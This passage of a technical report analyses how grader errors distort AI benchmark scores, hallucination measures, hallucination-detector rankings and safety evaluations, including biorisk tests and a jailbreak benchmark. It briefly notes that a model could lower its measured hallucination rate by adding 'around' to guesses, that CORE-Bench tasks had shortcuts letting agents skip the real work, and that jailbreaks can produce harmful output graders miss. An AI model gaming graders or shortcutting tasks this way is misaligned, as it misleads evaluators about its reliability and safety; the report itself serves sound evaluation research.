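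Repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy, since exact match was perfectly repeatable but was the least accurate grader in the test. Averaging several runs reduces random variation but does not correct a grader's consistent errors. If a grader wrongly rejects "Columbus" every time because the reference is "Cleveland", averaging ten runs will still give the wrong grade.

Longer answers and finer scales may be harder to mark consistently. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) had a language model score medical answers against references, and repeated the scoring on MedicationQA, a set of questions about medicines. The intraclass correlation was 0.69, so roughly 69% of the variation in scores came from differences between answers and the rest from differences between gradings. The same grader could still separate clear cases. It gave an average score of 0.00 to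 a model that named the wrong gene for a bone disorder and 0.92 to one that named the two correct genes, although the wrong answer had the higher token F1.

When Feng and colleagues ran earlier graders twice, "cannot judge" and intermediate marks such as "partial" were the least repeatable. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out of a score would remove mostly correct answers.

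Changing the language model behind a grader usually alters more marks than running the same one again. Replacing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra changed FactForm's scores by 0.033 on average, compared with about 0.02 for the two plain graders that give graded scores. Nearly all of FactForm's change came from 4.4% of the answers, where the two models filled in the form differently and the score often moved most of the way from 0 to 1. Anyone comparing scores from different months therefore needs to keep the same grader model or mark the old answers again with the new one.

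## How grader errors distort knowledge and hallucination scores

A benchmark score is the share of answers the grader marked correct, so each false rejection lowers it by one answer and each false acceptance raises it by one. Whether these errors cancel out depends on how many of the model's answers are correct, so the same grader can overstate what a weak model knows and understate what a strong one knows.

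### The expected score

Suppose a model answers a share θ of the questions correctly. The grader accepts some of these answers, in proportion to its sensitivity. It also accepts some of the wrong answers, in proportion to one minus its specificity. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the expected score *p* as the sum of the two:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

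Feng and colleagues' plain correct-or-incorrect grader had a sensitivity of 0.802 and a specificity of 0.973 when people checked the answers against the facts. For that grader, the formula becomes p = 0.027 + 0.775θ.

| True accuracy | Expected score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.066 | +0.016 |
| 0.12 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.492 | −0.108 |
| 0.90 | 0.725 | −0.175 |

The bias changes sign at a true accuracy of 0.12. Below that, the model gives so many wrong answers that false acceptances outnumber false rejections, even though the grader rarely accepts a wrong answer. The grader also limits scores to between 0.027, for a model that got everything wrong, and 0.802, for a model that got everything right.

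Adding questions doesn't reduce this bias. On a benchmark the size of SimpleQA, the standard error of a score near 0.49 is less than 0.01. A model with a true accuracy of 0.60 would still score 0.11 too low, and a confidence interval that accounted only for sampling error would be too narrow to include the true accuracy.

The bias is probably smaller on most benchmarks, because Feng and colleagues' test had many incomplete reference answers. With a sensitivity of 0.93 and the same specificity, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.84.

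### Gaps and rankings

If the grader has the same error rates on models A and B, the constant part of the formula cancels. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by Youden's J:

$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

With a J of 0.775, a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.75 points. The ranking stays correct as long as J is above 0, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting it takes roughly 1/J² times as many questions, or about two thirds more here.

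If two models are close in accuracy, a small difference in how often the grader accepts their correct answers (its sensitivity) can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A is right on 80% of the questions and model B on 76%, and the grader's specificity is 0.97 for both. A writes long sentences, so the grader accepts 80% of its correct answers, compared with 90% of B's. A then scores 64.6% and B scores 69.1%. Actual differences in sensitivity can be much larger, as they were when Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade terse and wordy systems.

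Fiedler found that grader errors reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the slightly better model scored 4.6 points lower on the raw marks. On biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and the 95% interval for Gemma's included 0. The grader's marks may therefore have contained almost no information about which of Gemma's biology answers were right.

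Preference rankings have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared language models' judgments with human votes on six chatbots and found that uncorrected judgments could change the chatbots' order.

A much larger distortion appeared on PHYBench, a set of physics problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check answers that benchmark graders had marked wrong. PHYBench's grader measures how many edits turn one formula into another. For one problem about the tension in a rope, the reference answer was √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the equivalent P/(3√6), and the grader scored it zero. The team removed flawed questions and graded new answers with a language model.

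| Model | Original grader, 100 questions | Language-model grader, 87 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol disappeared after the team replaced the grader and removed 13 questions. The removals favored GPT-5.6-Sol because the team looked for flaws only in questions that this model had failed. But even if it had scored zero on all 13, removing them would have raised its score only to 30.5%, so most of the change must come from the new grader. GPT-5.6-Sol presumably wrote answers in forms that the old grader could not match more often than Gemini did.

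### Errors near the top of a benchmark

As models improve, wrong answers become rare but correct answers that the grader might reject become more common. False rejections therefore make up a growing share of the answers marked wrong:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\text{sensitivity})}{\theta(1-\text{sensitivity}) + (1-\theta)\,\text{specificity}}$$

The table shows this share for a fairly good grader, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98.

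| True accuracy | Expected score | Marked failures that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.206 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.485 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.764 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.904 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 83% |

At a true accuracy of 0.95, about half of the answers marked wrong are correct. Progress is also harder to see, because a model that improved from 0.95 to 0.975 would make half as many mistakes, but the number of its answers marked wrong would fall by only about a quarter.

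CORE-Bench Hard showed this effect in December 2025. The benchmark gives an AI agent the code and data from a published paper, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed 35 of the 45 tasks, or 78%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini, who supplied the Claude Code setup, then reported several grading errors. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team that runs the leaderboard reports that it accepted the agent's answers on eight more tasks after a manual check and removed one task that was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%.

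These counts are slightly inconsistent. Eight more passes would bring the total to 43 of the remaining 44 tasks, leaving one failure, but the post reports two. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists 95.5%, which matches 42 of 44. On either count, at least seven of the ten answers marked as failures were correct.

Some of the errors came from the way the benchmark set its numerical tolerances. Its makers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, that interval is

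$$m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where *t* is about 4.3 for three runs. If all three runs give exactly the same number, *s* is 0 and the interval has no width. The grader then rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Other tasks had vague wording, so the agent could give a valid answer that the makers had not expected.

When the makers built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to expose these problems. According to the post, automated grading worked for up to about 80% of the benchmark, but the last 20% needed manual checks.

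In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined logs of agents' successes as well as failures on CORE-Bench Hard. They found errors in 15 tasks, seven of them in grading. In one case, the reference answer was a rounded value from a figure, and the grader rejected the unrounded value from a text file. But 20 tasks had shortcuts that let an agent get the answer without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default color order.

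Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% (95% interval 76% to 96%). That is lower than the regraded score of 95%, but the tasks were different and the interval is wide, so the shortcuts may not explain the drop.

Physics benchmarks show the same pattern on a larger scale. Ansari and colleagues attributed 148 of 152 marked failures on three benchmarks to the grader, the question or the reference, and four to the model. Grader errors were the most common cause on PHYBench and another benchmark that uses fixed rules. On the third, which also uses a language model, 18 of 22 failures came from faulty questions or references.

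Removing questions can also raise a score substantially without any change in grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 removed questions, dropping them would have raised its score to about 82%. Removing bad questions is reasonable, but this rise is weak evidence of grader error.

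### Uncertain grades and numerical ranges

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised both the questions and the grading instructions of SimpleQA. To find answers that the original instructions handled badly, the team collected replies from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a high setting that makes its output more random. They then read the replies on which the ten marks disagreed most.

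Four kinds of reply caused most of the trouble:

- correct answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
- numbers that were close to the reference, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference was 200
- claims that the information didn't exist or was hard to find
- vague refusals, such as a reply that a character in a television series had worked somewhere "for a very long time"

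This test misses consistent errors and gives no error rate, so it is mainly useful for deciding which instructions to rewrite.

The old instructions required numerical answers to match the reference to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range for each question. Of 201 numerical references, 89 still required an exact match, 84 allowed about 1% either way and 12 allowed about 5%. The other 16 were codes or errors rather than real quantities. For example, the accepted answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 changed from 8,282 to anything between 8,199 and 8,365.

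Changing the grading rule for numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, not a measure of word overlap. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so the rise corresponds to about 20 more correct marks. On the finished benchmark, GPT-5 led o3 by only 0.4 points, so changing this rule could shift a score by more than the gap between two leading models of that time.

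Some of the new marks may be false acceptances. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The accepted range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model that guessed 2.1 million would pass. A much narrower range would also have fixed the rejection of 2,111,532.

### "Incorrect" and "not attempted"

Hallucination scores depend on which wrong answers the grader counts as attempts. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and declines 20, but the grader marks ten of the incorrect answers as "not attempted".

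| Measure | True value | With ten wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, among all questions | 40% | 40% |
| Incorrect, among all questions | 40% | 30% |
| Incorrect, among attempts | 50% | 43% |
| Incorrect, among questions not answered correctly | 67% | 50% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 44.4 | 47.1 |

Any of the three middle rows could serve as a hallucination rate, and all three improve even though the model knows no more and declines no more questions. Checking only the share of correct answers would miss the problem. A grader with three marks can confuse them in six ways, and sensitivity and specificity don't distinguish a wrong answer marked "incorrect" from one marked "not attempted".

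In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) found grader errors on a Korean benchmark modeled on SimpleQA. When asked for the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, one model gave a meaningless name and added that no clear records existed. The correct answer is the soprano Sumi Jo, but the grader marked the reply as not attempted. It gave the same mark to an answer that named the wrong painter and to text that had broken down into gibberish.

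Ko and colleagues added examples of all three faults to the grader's instructions and told it to mark such answers as incorrect. On one model's answers, the grader's agreement with human experts on whether an answer was "incorrect" or "not attempted" rose from 75.3% to 97.6%. The experts followed the new definition, so part of the rise reflects a clearer rule rather than better interpretation of the answers.

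The two revisions of SimpleQA's instructions treat some refusals in opposite ways. If a model wrongly says that no record of a fact exists, Ko and colleagues mark the reply incorrect because the claim is false. Haas and colleagues want their grader to mark replies that say the information is unavailable as not attempted. A model that often gives such replies would have a higher hallucination rate on Ko and colleagues' Korean benchmark, even if it behaved identically on both.

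Small changes in wording can also change the grade. When the reference answer is 120,000, the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified count "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. A model could therefore reduce its measured hallucinations by adding "around" to its guesses.

These errors affect cautious models most, because they decline more questions that the grader can misgrade. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of questions and got 54.1% of those right, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 5% of its apparent refusals were really wrong answers, its true accuracy on attempted questions would be 49.6%. The same error rate would barely change the scores of Gemini, GPT-5 and o3, which declined few questions, so Claude would drop to fourth.

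False rejections also inflate hallucination rates, because a model appears to have made something up when the grader marks its correct answer as incorrect. The calculation for high scores applies directly to a model that attempts every question. If its true accuracy is 0.95, about half of its apparent hallucinations would be correct answers.

### How word-overlap labels inflated hallucination detectors

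A hallucination detector estimates whether an answer is false, often from signs of the model's uncertainty. Testing a detector requires answers labeled as true or false. Many studies get these labels from ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference in the same order. An answer that scores below a threshold, typically 0.3, counts as a hallucination.

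*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several detectors against these labels and against labels from GPT-4o-mini, a language model that compared meanings. The answers came from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) over three sets of questions.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, language-model labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, language-model labels |
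|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

All six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers with the new labels than with ROUGE labels, but three scored slightly or moderately higher on Llama's. With ROUGE labels, eRank ranked first for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, but semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, ranked first for both with the new labels.

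The largest drop was for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to its own words. On Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure. The drop is 31% of the original AUROC. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

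Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores, and those over 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold whether they were right or wrong. Eigenscore and eRank also follow length, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89. When a detector and the labels both mostly measure length, they will agree. In one experiment in *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without adding information, raised the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

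Random labeling errors would not have this effect. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, separate label errors that are independent of the detector's score from those that are correlated with it. Suppose a share *a* of the answers labeled correct are correct, and a share *b* of those labeled wrong are wrong. If the errors are independent of the detector's score, then

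$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The factor *a* + *b* − 1 is at most 1, so independent errors make a good detector look worse. Only correlated errors can make it look better than it is. The choice of grader can therefore favor particular methods. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone could exploit this by picking the grader to suit a method. Doing so improved the rankings of individual methods, including one that simply used answer length.

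The replacement labels in *The Illusion of Progress* also contain errors. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. About 74% of the errors that GPT-4o-mini flagged were real, compared with 40% of those that ROUGE flagged. Both figures would probably be higher on a random sample, but labeling errors clearly still affect the new AUROCs.

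Length is also a real signal, since false answers tended to be longer according to the language model's labels. When the prompts included five worked examples, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A detector that follows length therefore has some value, but scoring it with ROUGE labels overstates how well it detects false answers.

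### Choosing a confidence rule

Grading errors can also lead developers to choose a worse way of handling uncertainty. Many models can output a probability that an answer is correct. Developers can use this probability as is, adjust it with a formula fitted to labeled answers, or ignore it and give every answer the same probability. They often choose between these options using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better.

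Feng and colleagues derived exactly how a grader's errors change this comparison. For answer *i*, let p_ai and p_bi be the probabilities from rules *a* and *b*, Y_i the human label and s_i the grader's mark. Each answer has a weight w_i, which is 1/*n* in an ordinary average over *n* answers. Let Δ be the Brier score of *a* minus that of *b*, so that a negative value favors *a*. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{grader}} - \Delta_{\text{human}} = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

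The identity follows from expanding the squares. The terms that contain only probabilities are the same under both sets of labels, so they cancel and leave only the terms that involve grading errors.

For one correct answer in the test, an adjusted rule gave a probability of 0.72, and the raw confidence was 1.00. With the human label, the squared error is 0.08 for the adjusted rule and 0 for the raw confidence, so the raw confidence is better. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes the squared errors to 0.52 and 1.00 and makes the adjusted rule look better. The difference between the two errors (adjusted minus raw) shifts by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, where −0.28 is the difference between the two probabilities and −1 is the change in the label.

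A grading error does not affect the comparison between two confidence rules if both assign the answer the same probability, but it has a large effect if their probabilities differ widely. Two graders with equal error rates can therefore lead to different choices of rule. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer always favors the rule that is less confident in that answer, so strict grading favors underconfident rules.

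To see whether this happens in practice, Feng and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B answer questions from three benchmarks. They used exact-match labels to fit and choose the confidence rules, then tested the chosen rules on other questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 test answers that people judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong, so it put the models' accuracy at 48% instead of 82%. The researchers later repeated the test with new questions. The table compares the chosen rules with raw confidence.

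| Test | Answers | Brier score by exact match | Brier score by human labels | 95% interval for human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 141 | 0.239 better | 0.103 worse | 0.033 to 0.166 worse |
| New questions | 144 | 0.121 better | 0.017 worse | 0.031 better to 0.060 worse |

In the pilot, the mistake would have hidden many correct answers from users. If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones.

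The result on new questions is much weaker. The difference is in the same direction, but the interval includes zero, so the chosen rule may have been no worse than raw confidence. The interval excludes zero only if the 32 cases where a model declined to answer are counted as failures. The pilot is also small, and when the team split it by model and benchmark, only one of the six groups showed a clear difference.

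Better graders reduced the problem but did not always remove it. In the pilot, raw confidence scored highest under language-model graders that saw only the references, as it did under the human labels. On the new questions, an adjusted rule scored highest under these graders, but it was at most 0.017 worse than the best rule. In a third test, Qwen3-8B rated its confidence in 998 answers from other systems, and one adjusted rule scored slightly better than another under the human labels. Under most graders, the second-best rule scored highest, and it was 0.002 worse than the best. Under exact match and token F1, giving every answer the same probability scored highest, and this was 0.042 worse than the best.

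## How grader errors distort safety evaluations

Some safety evaluations test whether a model knows things that could help someone do harm, such as how to fix a failed virology experiment. False rejections in such a test make the model look less knowledgeable and therefore safer than it is, so its developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. False acceptances make it look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may delay a harmless model or block legitimate questions from biologists.

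### Errors near a decision threshold

Developers often compare a model's score on these tests with the scores of human experts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download and modify, so OpenAI cannot add safeguards after release. In one of its tests, TroubleshootingBench, test-takers read a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake, along with the failed result, and must identify what went wrong. Twelve PhD biologists took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models.

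Grader errors can make a model that is below that threshold appear to be above it, or the reverse. The table shows the expected scores that the formula gives for two invented cases. The strict grader has the same error rates as the one that marked the legal answers described earlier.

| Grader | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40.0% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 35.8% |
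| Lenient | 33.0% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 37.4% |

On a small test, a couple of grader errors can move a model below a threshold. In OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared models with experts on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. Exceeding a threshold of 36.4% requires 19 correct answers, so a model with 20 falls below it if the grader wrongly rejects two. Chance also affects the scores, since the standard error on 52 questions is about 7 percentage points.

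The threshold can also contain grading errors. If one grader marked the experts and the models with the same error rates, the errors would distort both scores, but a model that truly beat the experts would still be expected to score higher. However, experts may write short notes where models write paragraphs, and graders often have different error rates on short and long answers. OpenAI does not report who marked the experts' answers.

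According to Wallace and colleagues, the final decision depends on threat models and available safeguards as well as on whether the threshold is crossed.

### Open answers in biology tests

OpenAI's long-form biology questions ask for information that someone might need to create a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote the questions and a detailed rubric for them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The grader was a version of o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, without its safety mitigations. It compared each response with the rubric and had to recognize the required content however the tested model phrased it.

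OpenAI checked the grader's agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert, then revised the rubric and the grader based on the expert's feedback. The model card doesn't give the level of agreement, the number of answers the expert marked, or whether the grader was more often too strict or too lenient, so readers can't calculate the grader's sensitivity or specificity. OpenAI also doesn't report checking the revised grader on new answers, which matters because a prompt that fixes known mistakes can still do worse on a full dataset, as Shrestha found with product matching.

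ProtocolQA Open-Ended has a more familiar equivalence problem. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures, removed the options and asked for short answers, which GPT-4o graded. An experiment can fail for several reasons, so a model might suggest a fix that would work but isn't the one in the reference. It might also list six possible faults, one of which is right. Wallace and colleagues' overview of the tests gives no error rate for GPT-4o or for the long-form grader.

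All the models scored below the 19 experts' median of 42% on ProtocolQA. A second, higher baseline was 54%, which the model card describes as the experts' consensus and the companion paper describes as their 80th percentile. If a model truly matched that 54% and the grader had a specificity of 0.97, the grader would have to reject about a quarter of the model's correct answers to bring the score down to 42%. This is high, but not far above the one-fifth that Feng and colleagues measured for a plain grader with incomplete references.

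False rejections are the more important risk for OpenAI's conclusion because they lower scores, and low scores on the laboratory tests supported that conclusion. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology, and its safety advisers concluded that the result still fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Outside reviewers sent OpenAI 22 recommendations about this work, and none of those listed in the model card concerns grader accuracy.

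OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to what other open models could already do. Grader errors threaten this claim less, because errors that affect all models equally don't change how the models rank.

Refusals can produce a misleading zero even if the grader makes no mistakes. The released gpt-oss model scored about 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to search the web, the copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Counting refusals in a knowledge test as wrong answers rather than non-attempts would greatly understate the model's knowledge.

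These reporting gaps also occur for models other than gpt-oss. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's report on its o3 model with STREAM, a reporting standard, and found that it fully or partly met 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for the long-form questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) still lists ProtocolQA Open-Ended among the biological risk tests, but the decision the test informs has changed. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk. Once a developer has applied the safeguards for that level, a few false acceptances on a test of the same threshold no longer make much difference.

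Anthropic has made a similar move. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore assessed whether Mythos 5.1 can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. Answers at this level are probably harder to grade, since fewer people can check them and research problems often have no agreed reference answer.

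Evaluations can avoid equivalence errors by keeping the answer options. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, uses both rubric-marked open answers and multiple-response questions, where the model must select every correct option. A program can mark the selections without judging meaning. However, the options can reveal answers that a model couldn't have produced itself, and a model that misses one of four correct options fails the question, as does a model that misses all four.

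### Whole rubrics and split rubrics

When a rubric is long, a developer can give it to the grader whole or divide it into smaller decisions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods for RAND, a US research organization:

- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the whole rubric, the question and the response in one prompt, and returns a score.
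- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader marks each required item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model turns the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria, and a program adjusts the weights using synthetic examples.
- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

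The team tested these methods on four sets of responses that people had already scored. PERSUADE has 235 school essays. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, each marked by three biologists with doctorates. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software.

The table shows GPT-4.1's average error, which is the distance between its score and the human score as a fraction of the scale.

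| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Splitting the rubric into weighted criteria increased the error of all five graders in the study on both HarmBench and the essays. GPT-4.1's error more than doubled on HarmBench, but its increase on the essays was negligible. Dev and colleagues suggest that the method fitted the synthetic examples too closely. The scoring scale may also have contributed. Each HarmBench score is the sum of three people's yes-or-no votes, so it is 0 or 3 whenever they agree, while a weighted sum of many criteria can easily fall in between.

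This result is weaker evidence about biology rubrics, because the team did not try criteria decomposition on either biology set. The closest method it tried there was marking each item in a list separately. On BioTAQ, this reduced the error of the three smaller graders, with the largest drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155. It slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences could be due to chance. On TwistDNA, it increased the error of all five graders.

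Elaborate prompts can also fail completely. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four graders had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Such similar errors suggest that the rewritten rubric led the graders to give nearly every response the same score.

For biology, Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. The assistants' average error was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1 with a single rubric. After the team controlled for differences between graders, the gap was 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Marking the 48 answers cost about $0.16 with GPT-4.1 and $240 with an assistant.

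These figures may not apply to a current risk test. The graders are old, and none of them reasons at length before answering. The BioTAQ answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model, and graders can make more mistakes on answers from stronger ones. The average distance also treats scores that are too high and too low the same way, so it can't show whether a grader would make a dangerous model look safe. The report plots the direction of the errors separately.

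### Tests of harmful compliance

Other safety evaluations measure whether a model helps with requests that it should refuse. Most of these tests have no reference answer, so the grader classifies each response using a written definition of unsafe content. The research on aliases, partial matches and granularity therefore does not apply directly. Only the error arithmetic does, with unsafe responses taking the place of correct answers. Missing an unsafe response makes the model look safer than it is, while flagging a safe one makes it look more dangerous.

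A very high safety score shows that the grader wrongly flagged few safe responses, but not that it caught the unsafe ones. In OpenAI's tests, a language-model grader judged 99.6% of gpt-oss-120b's responses to requests for hateful content to be within policy. It therefore wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the responses. But it could have missed any number of unsafe ones, since a grader that passed everything would have given a score of 100%.

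MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is unusual in publishing both error rates for its jailbreak benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests. They sent each request in plain form and as jailbreaks, which are versions designed to get past a system's safeguards. A set of language models rated each response on how far it legitimized the harmful behavior and how far it enabled that behavior, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into a verdict of safe or unsafe.

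Compared with human labels, the evaluator judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its Youden's J is therefore 0.457, and a system with a true unsafe rate *u* would have an expected reported rate of

$$0.836u + 0.379(1-u) = 0.379 + 0.457u$$

True unsafe-response rates of 10% and 30% would appear as about 42% and 52%. A system that never gave an unsafe response would appear to have a rate of 38%.

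These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark. With a false-flag rate of 37.9%, the average reported unsafe rate could not be much below 37.9%, but it was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. If the evaluator caught 83.6% of unsafe responses, it flagged at most 11.08% of the safe responses to plain requests and 18.65% of those to jailbreaks. This is probably because the labeled responses were harder to judge than most. All 859 came from jailbreak prompts based on only 15 requests, whereas many of the benchmark's responses were probably plain refusals.

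The human labels also have limits. Nine people marked the first 40 responses, and their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two ratings it was based on. One person marked the rest.

### Grading against a reference system

MLCommons responds to these errors by grading systems relative to each other. Maple and colleagues divide each system's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system scored by the same evaluator. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". For "Excellent", the unsafe rate itself must be at most 0.1%. Maple and colleagues argue that the evaluator was stable enough for this comparison and that the shared reference offsets part of the common error.

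If the evaluator missed 16.4% of unsafe responses from every system and never flagged a safe one, every measured unsafe rate would shrink by the same proportion, and dividing one rate by another would still give the correct ratio. But false flags add nearly the same amount to every rate, which pulls the ratios toward 1. The table shows the effect of the published error rates when the reference system's true unsafe rate is 10%.

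| True unsafe rate | True ratio | Grade from true ratio | Measured ratio | Grade from measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 0.89 | Good |
| 10% | 1 | Good | 1.00 | Good |
| 30% | 3 | Poor | 1.22 | Good |
| 100% | 10 | Poor | 1.97 | Fair |

The actual distortion must be smaller, since the actual false-flag rate was lower. But even a false-flag rate of 5% would give the system with a true rate of 30% a measured ratio of 2.2 and a grade of "Fair" instead of "Poor".

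Maple and colleagues also report the difference between each system's unsafe rates with and without jailbreaks. Subtraction removes the constant that false flags add, as long as the evaluator's error rates are the same in both conditions. They probably aren't, because jailbreaks tend to produce responses in unusual formats. Three of the larger systems appeared to be safer with jailbreaks than without. The results don't show whether these systems recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave harmful responses in a form that the evaluator couldn't read.

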